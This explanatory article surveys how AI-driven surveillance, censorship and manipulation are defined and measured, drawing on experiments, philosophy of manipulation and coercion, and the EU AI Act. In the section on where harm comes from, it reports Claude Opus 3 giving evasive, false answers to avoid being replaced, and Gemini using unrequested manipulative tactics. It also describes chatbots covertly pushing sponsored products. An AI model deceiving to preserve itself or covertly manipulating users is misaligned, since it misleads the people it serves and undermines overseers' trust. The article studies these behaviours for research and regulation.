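# Surveillance, censorship and behavioural manipulation by AI systems: how the harms are defined and measured

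## What do surveillance, censorship and manipulation mean when AI is involved?

AI systems can watch people, restrict what they say or read, and influence what they believe and do. Governments, companies and individuals did all of this long before computers, but software lets them do it on a larger scale. A camera can compare every passing face with a list of wanted people, a filter can check every post on a platform, and a chatbot can hold a separate sales conversation with each of a shop's customers. Researchers, courts and regulators have tried to define and count the resulting harms, and have found both difficult.

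Surveillance is the systematic collection and analysis of information about people in order to identify, track or sort them. One AI example is live facial recognition, which police used on a busy London street to check tourists, shoppers and office workers against a watchlist (Reuters, *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, 2026). The Metropolitan Police credit the technology with helping to arrest around 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) calls it "a mass surveillance tool", citing the more than 3 million people scanned in London in a year. Mass surveillance usually means monitoring large populations without individual suspicion, though people disagree about whether it also covers analysing data that an agency has bought.

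Censorship is the suppression of what people can say or find out. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) defines it more narrowly for AI systems, as content restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out under regulatory compulsion. This definition does not cover a platform's deletion of posts for purely commercial reasons, though other definitions differ. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that Qwen, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba with more than 3 billion downloads, does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong and omits the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square. Censorship can also take the form of false answers. When Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate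 whom China imprisoned, it described him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology, an answer that would give no hint of the error to a reader who had never heard of Liu.

Manipulation needs to be distinguished from several related concepts. Influence is the broadest and covers anything that changes a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion is influence through honest reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses or corrupts the person's reasoning, often through deception, which is the deliberate causing of a false belief. Coercion uses threats or force to remove or penalise the person's acceptable options. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, says that experts often describe manipulation as influencing someone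 to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. It adds that researchers disagree about how to distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence in practice. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden, intended or harmful.

A shopping assistant with secret instructions fits most of these accounts. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had a chatbot help people choose an e-book. Participants did not know that the researchers had marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored and instructed the chatbot to push those titles.

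### The systems involved

Four kinds of software do most of the work in cases like these.

Face recognition works in three steps, according to a 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a numerical template, and compares that template with those on a watchlist to produce a similarity score between 0 and 1. Some police systems disregard any score below 0.6. A higher threshold would produce fewer false matches but miss more of the people the police are looking for. If a score clears the threshold, officers near the camera receive an alert and decide what to do. Otherwise, the system deletes the image. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live face recognition.

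A language model, the software inside a chatbot, produces text one fragment at a time, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Developers adjust the model with further training, often on people's ratings of its answers. Whoever deploys it can also add instructions that the user never sees. Either the further training or these instructions can lead the model to refuse a request or give a sales pitch.

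A content classifier takes a post or an image and assigns it to categories such as hate speech or sexual material, usually with a score for each. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a classifier that other companies can use in their products. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) ran it weekly from July to September 2025 and recorded a flagging rate of 2.4%. A flag is only a label, and the operator decides whether to remove the content. A recommender chooses what appears in a feed. It predicts how likely a particular user is to click on, watch or reply to each available item, then ranks the items by a combination of those predictions.

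### Where the harm comes from

The same harm can have quite different origins, and the origin affects both who is responsible and how anyone would go about measuring it.

In the simplest case, a person or organisation uses AI as a tool. For example, a police force points a camera at a street, or a fraudster uses a chatbot to write messages that persuade strangers to hand over money. The bookshop experiment is another example, because the chatbot pushed sponsored titles on its operators' instructions.

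Other harms arise when a company tunes a product towards a target, without anyone deciding to harm a particular user. One such target is engagement. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which AI products optimised for engagement, including some companion apps, fostered psychological dependence, reinforced harmful beliefs or encouraged dangerous actions. Another target is legal compliance, which can lead to censored answers without any official seeing a user's question. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and a provider whose service could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before release. The regulator also checks services after release. After a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported, in a passage that Pan and Xu quote, that companies had improved how accurately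 their systems blocked politically sensitive and pornographic content.

Finally, manipulative behaviour may come from the model itself, without anyone having asked for it. Training on human feedback could plausibly produce it, because such training rewards answers that people approve of, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may reward manipulating them. Evidence is harder to find, because experimenters usually induce part of the behaviour they are looking for. In one transcript reproduced in their review, researchers had instructed Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, and then showed it messages suggesting that a new model would replace it. The model gave evasive and false answers, following a plan in its written reasoning. This was deceptive, but the researchers had come close to requesting it with their instruction.

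Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, come closer to isolating the model's contribution. The Google DeepMind team had Gemini 3 Pro discuss public policy with members of the public while covertly trying to win them over to one side. In some conversations, the team gave the model hidden instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, and these appeared in 30.3% of responses. In others, the team gave it only the covert goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. The tactics still appeared in 8.8% of those responses without being requested, although the experimenters had supplied the covert goal.

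Real cases often have more than one of these origins. A chatbot may avoid a subject because its developer installed a filter, or because decades of censorship removed the subject from the Chinese-language web pages used in training. Pan and Xu tested the second explanation by asking the same questions in Chinese and in English. The models refused more often in Chinese, as expected if training data matters, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. Training data alone therefore cannot explain why Chinese and foreign models differ. Pan and Xu consider regulation a likely factor, but caution that their observational study does not prove it caused the refusals.

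### How one harm feeds another

Surveillance produces data about individuals that can be used to tailor messages to them. So far, tailoring seems to make messages only modestly more persuasive. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on personalised AI persuasion as mixed, with some studies finding an extra effect of around 3 percentage points and others finding little or no extra effect.

A government that wants to punish the author of an anonymous post, or someone in a crowd, first has to identify them, which AI surveillance systems help it do. People who expect punishment may then keep quiet, even if no one deletes their posts. Researchers use the term "chilling effect" for lawful speech or action that people give up because they fear being watched or punished. Fear of punishment can also lead companies to censor more. Chinese internet firms must monitor and remove content on their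 own platforms, and a regulator can fine them or shut them down, so a firm that is unsure what is banned has good reason to remove more than the rules require.

Censorship can in turn make manipulation easier. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to doubt that AI persuasion will work as well in daily life as in the laboratory. One is that people encounter competing viewpoints, which limits the influence of any single source. Censorship weakens that protection when it removes the competing viewpoints.

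### Measuring what did not happen

All of these harms consist partly of things that never happened, such as a post that someone decided not to write or a book that a customer would otherwise have picked. This makes them hard to measure. According to POST, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, and these led to 962 arrests. The figures are useful for studying the people the cameras picked out, but they don't cover anyone who may have stayed away from a demonstration because of the cameras.

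When researchers cannot observe a harm, they measure a proxy, something that stands in for it. They also find a comparison group, people or systems as similar as possible but without the suspected cause, to estimate what would have happened otherwise. In an experiment, this is the control group, and the researchers assign people to it at random.

The bookshop experiment shows how both work. Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned 2,012 regular e-book readers to one of five versions of the shop. The chatbot versions ran on five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and results did not differ significantly between models. A fifth of the books were sponsored, so participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score in the last column is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored.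 Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

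Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after contact with the system, compared with a control group. The persuading chatbot raised sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points compared with the neutral chatbot, and by 38.8 points compared with the search page. The first figure is the better estimate of the effect of the instruction to persuade, because the second also includes any effect of the chat format.

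Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the influence succeeds, which here means that a participant ends up with a worse book than they would have chosen alone. The researchers could not observe this directly, so they offered each participant a dollar in place of the book. Roughly a third kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. Once participants learned which titles were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and hardly at all in the search group. The outcome harm was therefore small on this proxy. Process harm is the wrong in how someone is influenced, whatever the result. The concealed version clearly involved process harm, because the assistant steered people while hiding that it was doing so.

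In the table, openly labelled promotion influenced almost as many people as unlabelled promotion, and the difference was not statistically significant. The version designed to hide its intent influenced fewer people. A high efficacy figure therefore shows that people were influenced, but not whether they were manipulated.

Propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative tactics under stated conditions, is meant to fill that gap. In the bookshop, it might be the share of the chatbot's replies that invent a deadline or play on guilt. Akbulut and colleagues measured it with a model judge, a second language model that labels the outputs of the first, which looked for eight such tactics. They measured efficacy separately, against a control group who read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model. On public policy, Gemini changed more minds than the cards did, whether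 or not it was instructed to manipulate. With those instructions it used the tactics more than three times as often, but it was not significantly more effective. Propensity serves as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm, and neither can substitute for the other.

Laboratory studies may also overstate how well AI manipulation works in the real world. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that it is widespread there yet, or that it is more effective there than what humans write. Outside the laboratory, distributing a message often costs more than producing it, and people have more to lose from changing their minds.

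The usual proxy for censorship by chatbots is the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines to fulfil. This rate can overstate or understate censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which asked models about political figures, counted some answers as refusals when the model said it did not know the person. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that 23% of answers to political requests in Chinese deflected the user, for example towards official channels, without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. A count of refusals would miss these answers. A comparison group helps with the risk of overstatement. When Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time and the five American ones less than 3%. The gap was considerably smaller on the 30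 least sensitive questions, which is hard to explain if the Chinese models were simply less capable.

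## Where does persuasion end and manipulation or coercion begin?

In the bookshop experiment, the chatbot instructed to persuade got about three in five people to choose a sponsored book. Whether it manipulated them depends on how manipulation is defined, which philosophers have not agreed on. Most place it between rational persuasion and coercion, but plenty of harmless behaviour, such as dressing up for a job interview, also falls there.

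### Five accounts of manipulation

One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, but there are counterexamples to both a strict and a loose reading of this. Subliminal advertising would fit the strict reading if it worked the way people imagine, with a message too brief to notice making someone buy a drink without thinking about whether they wanted one. Few real cases are like this. A woman whose brother makes her feel guilty about missing a family dinner may think about it a good deal before she gives in, so on the strict reading he has not bypassed her reason. The looser reading covers every influence that works through something other than reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives counterexamples to this too, such as graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which are not obviously manipulative even when smokers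 learn nothing new from them.

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), Moti Gorin argues that a manipulator can work entirely through the target's reasoning. In one of his cases, Jones, a religious sceptic running for US president, quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. They infer that Jones is like them and vote for Jones. The tactic depends on their ability to draw that inference. Someone who holds that manipulation bypasses reasoning could reply that Jones still corrupts the voters' reasoning by giving them a false belief.

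Gorin therefore adds Candidate Green, who cares only about global warming and knows that she cannot win on that platform. She has pollsters find out which other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively, and wins. Then she pushes through emissions policies that most of her supporters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the correct ones, so her voters were responding to good reasons. He still judges that Green manipulated them, because she chose her platform only because it was popular.

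The case is complicated because Green also plays down what she most wants to do in office, and a voter who feels manipulated may be objecting to that. Another of Gorin's examples has the same complication. Someone gives a friend two months of sound advice to make a future lie more believable, but has to leave the country before telling it. In both examples the arguments are good, but the person making them hides a purpose. The examples count heavily against the bypassing view, but they are consistent with the view that manipulation is hidden influence.

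The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. On his account, beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. For instance, a belief should be true and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals, and deception is the case where the faulty state is a belief. Shakespeare's Iago is a good example because he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions. Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, objects with the case of Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he made or he will hurt himself. This looks like manipulation, yet Mark need not be giving her a false belief or a misplaced feeling. In Noggle's 2025 version of the theory, such pressure also induces a mistake, that of acting against one's own better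 judgement. It is not obvious that Carola makes this mistake, since she may judge it best to eat a bad lunch to keep Mark safe.

Theorists also disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle's original account used the manipulator's own view of what the target ought to believe, want or feel, while others use an objective standard. The choice matters for software, which may have no such view.

Cases like Mark's suggest that manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced, and not quite forced, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Nagging and peer pressure easily fit this account, and fear of being watched might too. Pure misdirection does not, because a conjuror or a liar may exert no pressure. Most writers in this tradition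 therefore claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation, which leaves open what pressure and trickery have in common.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), the most influential account in writing about technology, defines manipulation as hidden influence. It supports this definition with two stories about a person who loves martinis but should not drink. In the first, friends parade fine martinis in front of her until she has one. She knows what they are doing, so the bad decision is still her own. In the second, different friends secretly plan to keep her sober, and post articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know she will see them. The articles steer her towards a decision she would endorse, but Susser and colleagues still consider this manipulation, which on their account requires neither a falsehood nor a bad outcome.

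Many AI researchers still draw the line roughly here. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert, although Akbulut and colleagues' working definition is closer to bypassing someone's capacity to reason.

The guilt trip is again a difficult case, because the target usually knows what is going on. Hiddenness is also not enough to make influence manipulative. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, points out that a nurse who assists at an operation influences the patient unnoticed but manipulates nobody. Klenk does grant the account one strength, which is that it clearly separates manipulation from coercion. If manipulation need not be hidden, it is hard to explain what is wrong with it when the target sees the influence and willingly goes along, or why it isn't coercion when she goes along unwillingly.

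Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A persuader chooses a method because it helps the other person see their reasons, whereas a manipulator chooses whatever works. Klenk turns this into two tests: whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed any reasons to the target, and whether the chosen method does reveal reasons. Influence that fails either test is manipulation. This definition covers Mark's threat, Green's speeches and the cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level because people then eat more of it. It also covers people who sulk or charm their way to what they want without any plan to mislead.

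Klenk's definition of manipulation is broad. It seems to cover a job applicant who picks a smart suit for its effect on the interviewer, because the suit reveals little about whether to hire her. Klenk accepts that manipulation is often harmless, for example between lovers, and treats its wrongness as a separate matter that depends on context. A researcher who counted manipulation by this definition would get a high number that included a lot of behaviour nobody minds.

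Some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argues that it is a cluster of features, such as exploiting a weakness or hiding what one is doing, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence prompted the complaint, and whether that feature is a problem. This approach is useful for measurement because a researcher can count lies, undisclosed sponsors and guilt trips separately without first deciding which of them count as manipulation.

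### Coercion depends on a baseline

Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Coercion does interfere with options, and Allen Wood describes it as removing all the acceptable alternatives. Susser and colleagues give the example of a car dealer who wants her sales staff to work late. She can argue that summer evenings bring in customers or offer overtime pay, and the staff can refuse either way. If she threatens to fire anyone who goes home, she may leave them only one acceptable option. The threat works only because the staff can still think clearly.

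The distinction between changing people's minds and changing their options is not clear-cut. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, retells a story by Joel Rudinow about a man called Smith who wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic. The admitting officer refuses, so Smith says he will climb the water tower and make a scene. Half an hour later the police bring him back and suggest that the clinic keep him overnight, and the officer has to admit him. Smith fooled the police, while the officer knew what Smith was doing but had no alternative left. Most people would still say that Smith manipulated both the police and the officer.

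Coercion usually works through threats, so a theory of coercion has to distinguish threats from offers. *Coercion*, by Maximilian Kiener, describes Robert Nozick's 1969 approach. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Both definitions need a point of comparison, which Nozick called the baseline. It can be statistical (what would normally happen) or moral (what ought to happen).

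A proposal can be compared with what normally happens or with what ought to happen, and the two baselines often give the same result. "Your money or your life" is a threat on either one, because people who keep their wallets are not normally shot and should not be. In Nozick's best-known example, the baselines give different results. A slave owner beats a slave every morning. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick used the baseline the slave would prefer, which is never being beaten, and concluded that the owner was making a threat.

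Later writers have disagreed about which baseline to use. *Coercion* (2026), a set of teaching notes, reports and accepts Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet is making a poorer offer, not a threat. Those who favour a moral baseline can explain why, since the merchant presumably owes nobody the old price. They can also explain why "sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercive and "do your job or I will fire you" is not.

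Alan Wertheimer added the condition that the victim must be morally entitled to give in. For example, a threat to trample someone's flowers would not entitle them to kill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer also allowed for several baselines, with the choice between them depending on the question at issue.

Critics of moral baselines reply that a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot is coercing him legitimately. Joel Feinberg thought that even an offer could coerce. In his example, a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. The millionaire did not cause her situation, but he takes advantage of her having no acceptable alternative. Anyone who counts coercive messages must therefore first decide what the recipients were entitled to, or could normally expect.

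### Four features of an AI system to measure

Philosophers' examples of manipulation involve people with motives. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) chose four features that researchers could examine in software, even if its designers never meant it to manipulate anyone. These features are incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

**Incentives.** A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise the system's reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, a chart in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has separate kinds of node for the system's decisions, for relevant facts about the world, and for the reward. Take a recommender that picks posts for a user every day. Today's posts (a₁) affect the user's tastes and mood tomorrow (s₂), and these affect how much the user clicks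 tomorrow (r₂). If the training adds up clicks over many days, the diagram contains this path:

a₁ → s₂ → r₂

A recommender system can raise its reward by changing the user. This gives it an instrumental control incentive, which exists for any variable that lies on a path from the system's action to its reward in a causal diagram. Training the system only on today's clicks removes tomorrow's reward from the diagram, along with the path that runs through the user to that reward. But a company that repeatedly retrains its recommender and keeps the most profitable versions may still be selecting for long-term influence, even if that influence is not part of the objective.

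A diagram of this sort shows what a system has an incentive to do, but the system may never learn to do it, for example because it has too little data or capacity. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, as when a language model imitates manipulative passages in its training text. Whoever draws the diagram also has to choose the nodes, which means deciding where a user's beliefs stop and their preferences begin. As of 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied these diagrams to language models.

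**Intent.** Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about the system's inner experience. Hal Ashton adapted a four-part test from criminal law: the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. Researchers can also test for intent by changing the effects of the system's actions and seeing whether it adapts. If it keeps finding new ways to influence people whenever the old ones stop working, its influence is probably not due to chance.

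The first method requires knowing what the system values and what it predicts, which nobody can observe directly in a language model. There is also no agreed threshold for how much planning counts as intent. Leaving intent out creates a different problem, because systems that learn by trial and error sometimes act at random, and one of these actions could happen to be covert, harmful and profitable. A definition that counts this as manipulation seems too broad if the system never does it again.

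**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call an influence persuasion if people are aware of it and assent to it, and coercion if people are aware of it and do not assent. That would make an ordinary guilt trip coercive, which seems wrong because the target usually still has acceptable options. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) propose how lawmakers could define manipulation. They recommend covertness as a good proxy but warn that it fails for guilt trips and similar tactics.

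Researchers can measure covertness by asking people what they noticed, as in the bookshop study. But people can be wrong about what a system is doing, and asking whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear what people must be unaware of for influence to count as covert. A user might know that a feed is personalised without knowing what it optimises for, and few people know how the company trained the system behind it.

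One definition holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Applying this definition requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Comparing her with how she was before doesn't work, because people change anyway, often for the better, as when they learn something from the news. Researchers have instead tried to estimate the "natural shifts" a user would have gone through without a recommender system. But the user might otherwise have had a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. And if people would have become more polarised without the system, it is hard to see why that outcome should be the standard.

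Measuring harm raises Nozick's problem in a different form, because it requires a baseline, and choosing one involves a judgement about how people's lives ought to go. Some researchers avoid this judgement by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, which would include a maths tutor that reorders exercises to help a student learn. Carroll and colleagues find it more promising to ask users directly, for instance how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and to ask them later whether they approve of how they have changed. Later approval is weaker evidence than an earlier wish, because a skilful manipulator could produce the approval as well as the change.

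### Can software manipulate without human-like intentions?

An algorithm might test different layouts, notifications and messages, and keep whichever ones make people buy the most. It could easily end up with tactics that everyone would call manipulative if a person had picked them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case to discuss whether a system can manipulate people without human-like intentions.

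People do not seem to need a conscious plan to manipulate others. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks they are manipulative although Joan never consciously intends that effect. Small children also manipulate their parents before they can form complicated intentions. If these descriptions are right, the lack of a deliberate scheme does not prove that software cannot manipulate people. But they do not show that it can, because Joan and the children want something, and it is debatable whether software does.

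Philosophers have proposed several ways around this problem. Some say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely "manipulation-like". Others focus on the designers, who may not have taken enough care to keep their product from using such tactics. On Klenk's view, the algorithm could manipulate in the full sense, because manipulation depends on a lack of concern for whether the influence shows people their reasons. An algorithm that keeps the best-selling message does so whether or not the message reveals any reasons, so its design almost guarantees that it fails Klenk's first test. The drawback is that it fails even when the best-selling message is an honest list of the product's benefits.

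The behavioural reading of intent is probably the most workable for measurement, because researchers can test whether a system's tactics follow a pattern, and whether that pattern tracks a reward, without a theory of machine minds. They can count how often Gemini used manipulative tactics that nobody had requested, for example, whether or not they call the behaviour intentional. Carroll and colleagues stress, however, that attributing intent to a system does not absolve its designers.

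### A deal that ends tonight

A single case shows how far apart the accounts are. An assistant in a shopping app tells a user that the half-price deal on an audiobook subscription ends tonight. Consider five versions:

- **True claim:** the price does double tomorrow.
- **False claim:** the price will be the same tomorrow.
- **Hidden commission:** the claim is true, but the app earns money if the user subscribes, and the assistant does not mention it.
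- **Lonely user:** the claim is true, but the system sends it late at night in the tone of a friend, because its data show that this user buys when lonely. The user does not know this.
- **Blocked cancellation:** the claim is true, but the user later tries to cancel and the app provides no way to do it.

The table applies each account to each version. "Arguable" means the answer depends on a detail or on a disputed reading of the account.

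| Version | Bypasses reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Carelessness | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim | No | No | Arguable | No | Arguable | No |
| False claim | No | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden commission | No | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | No |
| Lonely user | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blocked cancellation | No | No | Yes | No | Arguable | Arguable |

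A discount that really ends tonight gives the user a reason to decide today. It also puts some pressure on her, so anyone who defines manipulation as pressure has to say how much is too much. It isn't coercion, because tomorrow's full price is just a worse offer, as with Frankfurt's merchant. If the same discount returns every Monday, the deadline is still real, but the message misleads her about what she would lose by waiting, and a fact-checker who looked only at the literal claim would miss this. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone keeps a traveller off a plane by mentioning real crashes.

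The oddest result in the table is that a plain lie does not count as bypassing on the strict reading, because the user reasons well from a false premise. This is a good reason not to build a measure on that reading.

How to classify the hidden commission depends largely on what the user believed. If she took the assistant for a neutral adviser, she has a false belief and the case is close to trickery. If she never thought about it, she may have no false belief, but the commission is still hidden from her. Disclosing it would remove that objection, though it might hardly change what she does, as with the "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop. One system could therefore count as manipulative and another not, even if they had nearly the same effect on sales.

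A lonely user might receive a friendly reminder about a discount on audiobooks, with nothing false in it. The message is objectionable because of how the system chose its timing and tone, and the evidence for that is in the company's data and code, not in the transcript. It is harder to say whether the message bypassed her reasoning or led her feelings astray, since a lonely person can have a good reason to want audiobooks.

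Blocking cancellation barely involves persuasion. Carroll and colleagues mention "roach motel" subscriptions, which are easy to start and much harder to leave. The user understands her position. On a moral baseline, she is entitled to stop paying, so refusing to let her leave makes her worse off than she should be. On a statistical baseline, the answer could change if most subscriptions were equally hard to cancel, though it would be odd to excuse the company because the practice is common. The degree of obstruction also matters, since requiring a tedious phone call still leaves her an acceptable way out and is closer to pressure, while offering no way to cancel is closer to coercion.

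### What a sale does not reveal

The user may subscribe in all five versions, and an efficacy figure would not show whether honest information, a lie or a well-timed appeal to loneliness led her to do so. The problem is worse with blocked cancellation, because a count of people who stay includes both trapped and satisfied users. Outcome harm doesn't settle whether the system manipulated someone either, because the lonely user may love her audiobooks and, on the hidden-influence account, still have been manipulated.

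Telling these cases apart takes evidence of how the influence worked, and each account calls for a different kind. To look for trickery, researchers can compare what users came to believe with the facts. To look for hidden influence, they can ask users what they knew, or tell a random half of them about the commission and compare how many in each half subscribe. To look for pressure, they can give some users an extra week to decide and compare their choices with those of the other users. To look for coercion, they can try to cancel a subscription.

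Testing for intent or carelessness requires an experiment on the system itself. Researchers could move the commission to a rival audiobook service and change nothing else. If the assistant's recommendations and talk of deadlines shift to the rival too, they were probably never meant to benefit the user.

None of these tests covers every account, and some of their results will conflict. Few participants in the bookshop experiment gave up their book after learning which titles were sponsored, which could mean that most endorsed their choice and so were not manipulated. Susser and colleagues would disagree, since the martini lover also endorsed her decision. A complete record of the conversation would not always be enough to identify manipulation. Candidate Green's speeches contained good arguments for good policies, so a reader would also have to know why she gave them.

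## How does the law decide that an AI system manipulates?

To fine a company for manipulation, a regulator needs a definition that can settle whether it happened, even if philosophers still disagree about cases like Candidate Green's. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, provides one in Article 5(1)(a), which bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's decisions in a significantly harmful way. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains the wording most fully. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the article is interpreted.

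As the European Commission reads it, the ban applies only if a case meets all four of these conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
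4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique, through the distorted behaviour, to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the bans by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats this link as a fifth condition.

### The technique

The Act defines none of the three kinds of technique. The European Commission describes subliminal techniques as those that influence people without their awareness, such as an image that flashes past too quickly to register or a voice masked by other sounds. It extends the category to misdirection and to altering a user's sense of time to make them impatient.

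Purposefully manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses in a way that undermines a person's free choice. A technique can count as purposefully manipulative even if no human intended the manipulation. The European Commission says a system could learn to manipulate people unprompted from training data that contains many examples of manipulation, citing Carroll and colleagues. The Commission adds that a system could also learn this during training on human feedback, if manipulating people earns better ratings.

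Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" does not count, provided the company has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It is unclear how often a tactic has to appear before it stops being incidental, so a regulator could argue either way about a rate like the 8.8% that Akbulut and colleagues found for Gemini.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. A model's accidental false statements are generally not banned if the company has warned users about them, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

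Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the ban to techniques that people notice but cannot resist. A chatbot's guilt trip could therefore fall under the ban, but it could not if the Act covered only hidden influence.

### The distorted decision

The European Commission borrows its interpretation of "material distortion" from a 2005 EU directive on unfair commercial practices. Under that directive, an authority has to show only that a practice is likely to affect the average consumer's decision, not that it changed anyone's. The average consumer is a hypothetical person who is reasonably well informed and observant. Courts judge for themselves how this person would react, and don't need proof that the practice misled a given percentage of customers.

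Under the AI Act, authorities judge manipulation by a system's effect on an average member of the group it affects. This works badly for a chatbot that adapts to each user, so they may also look at the effect on a specific person. The Court of Justice has held in consumer cases that even accurate information can mislead. This could matter for an audiobook deal that is truthfully advertised as ending tonight but returns every Monday.

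The ban can apply because of a system's effect, even if the provider didn't intend that effect. In one of the Commission's examples, a wellbeing chatbot meant to keep people healthy pushes some users into excessive exercise without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. The ban applies if the provider failed to take measures against such effects.

### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether it is significant, the European Commission suggests looking at:

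- how severe it is
- the context, and whether effects build up over time
- its intensity and how many people it affects
- how vulnerable those people are
- how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

Minor injuries such as bruises would normally not count as significant harm, but lasting damage to someone's health would. There is no fixed monetary threshold for a significant loss.

The harm condition excludes a lot of manipulation. The bookshop assistant that concealed its sales pitch probably used a deceptive technique, but the worst likely result was that a customer bought a disappointing e-book. The assistant might not meet the condition even if it served millions of customers, because the European Commission counts scale as a factor but still wants the effect on each individual to be significant. The consumer directive has no such threshold and could still apply.

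The ban also doesn't cover a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal messages to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefit is large. Susser and colleagues would probably call this manipulation, as they did when friends secretly kept the martini lover sober.

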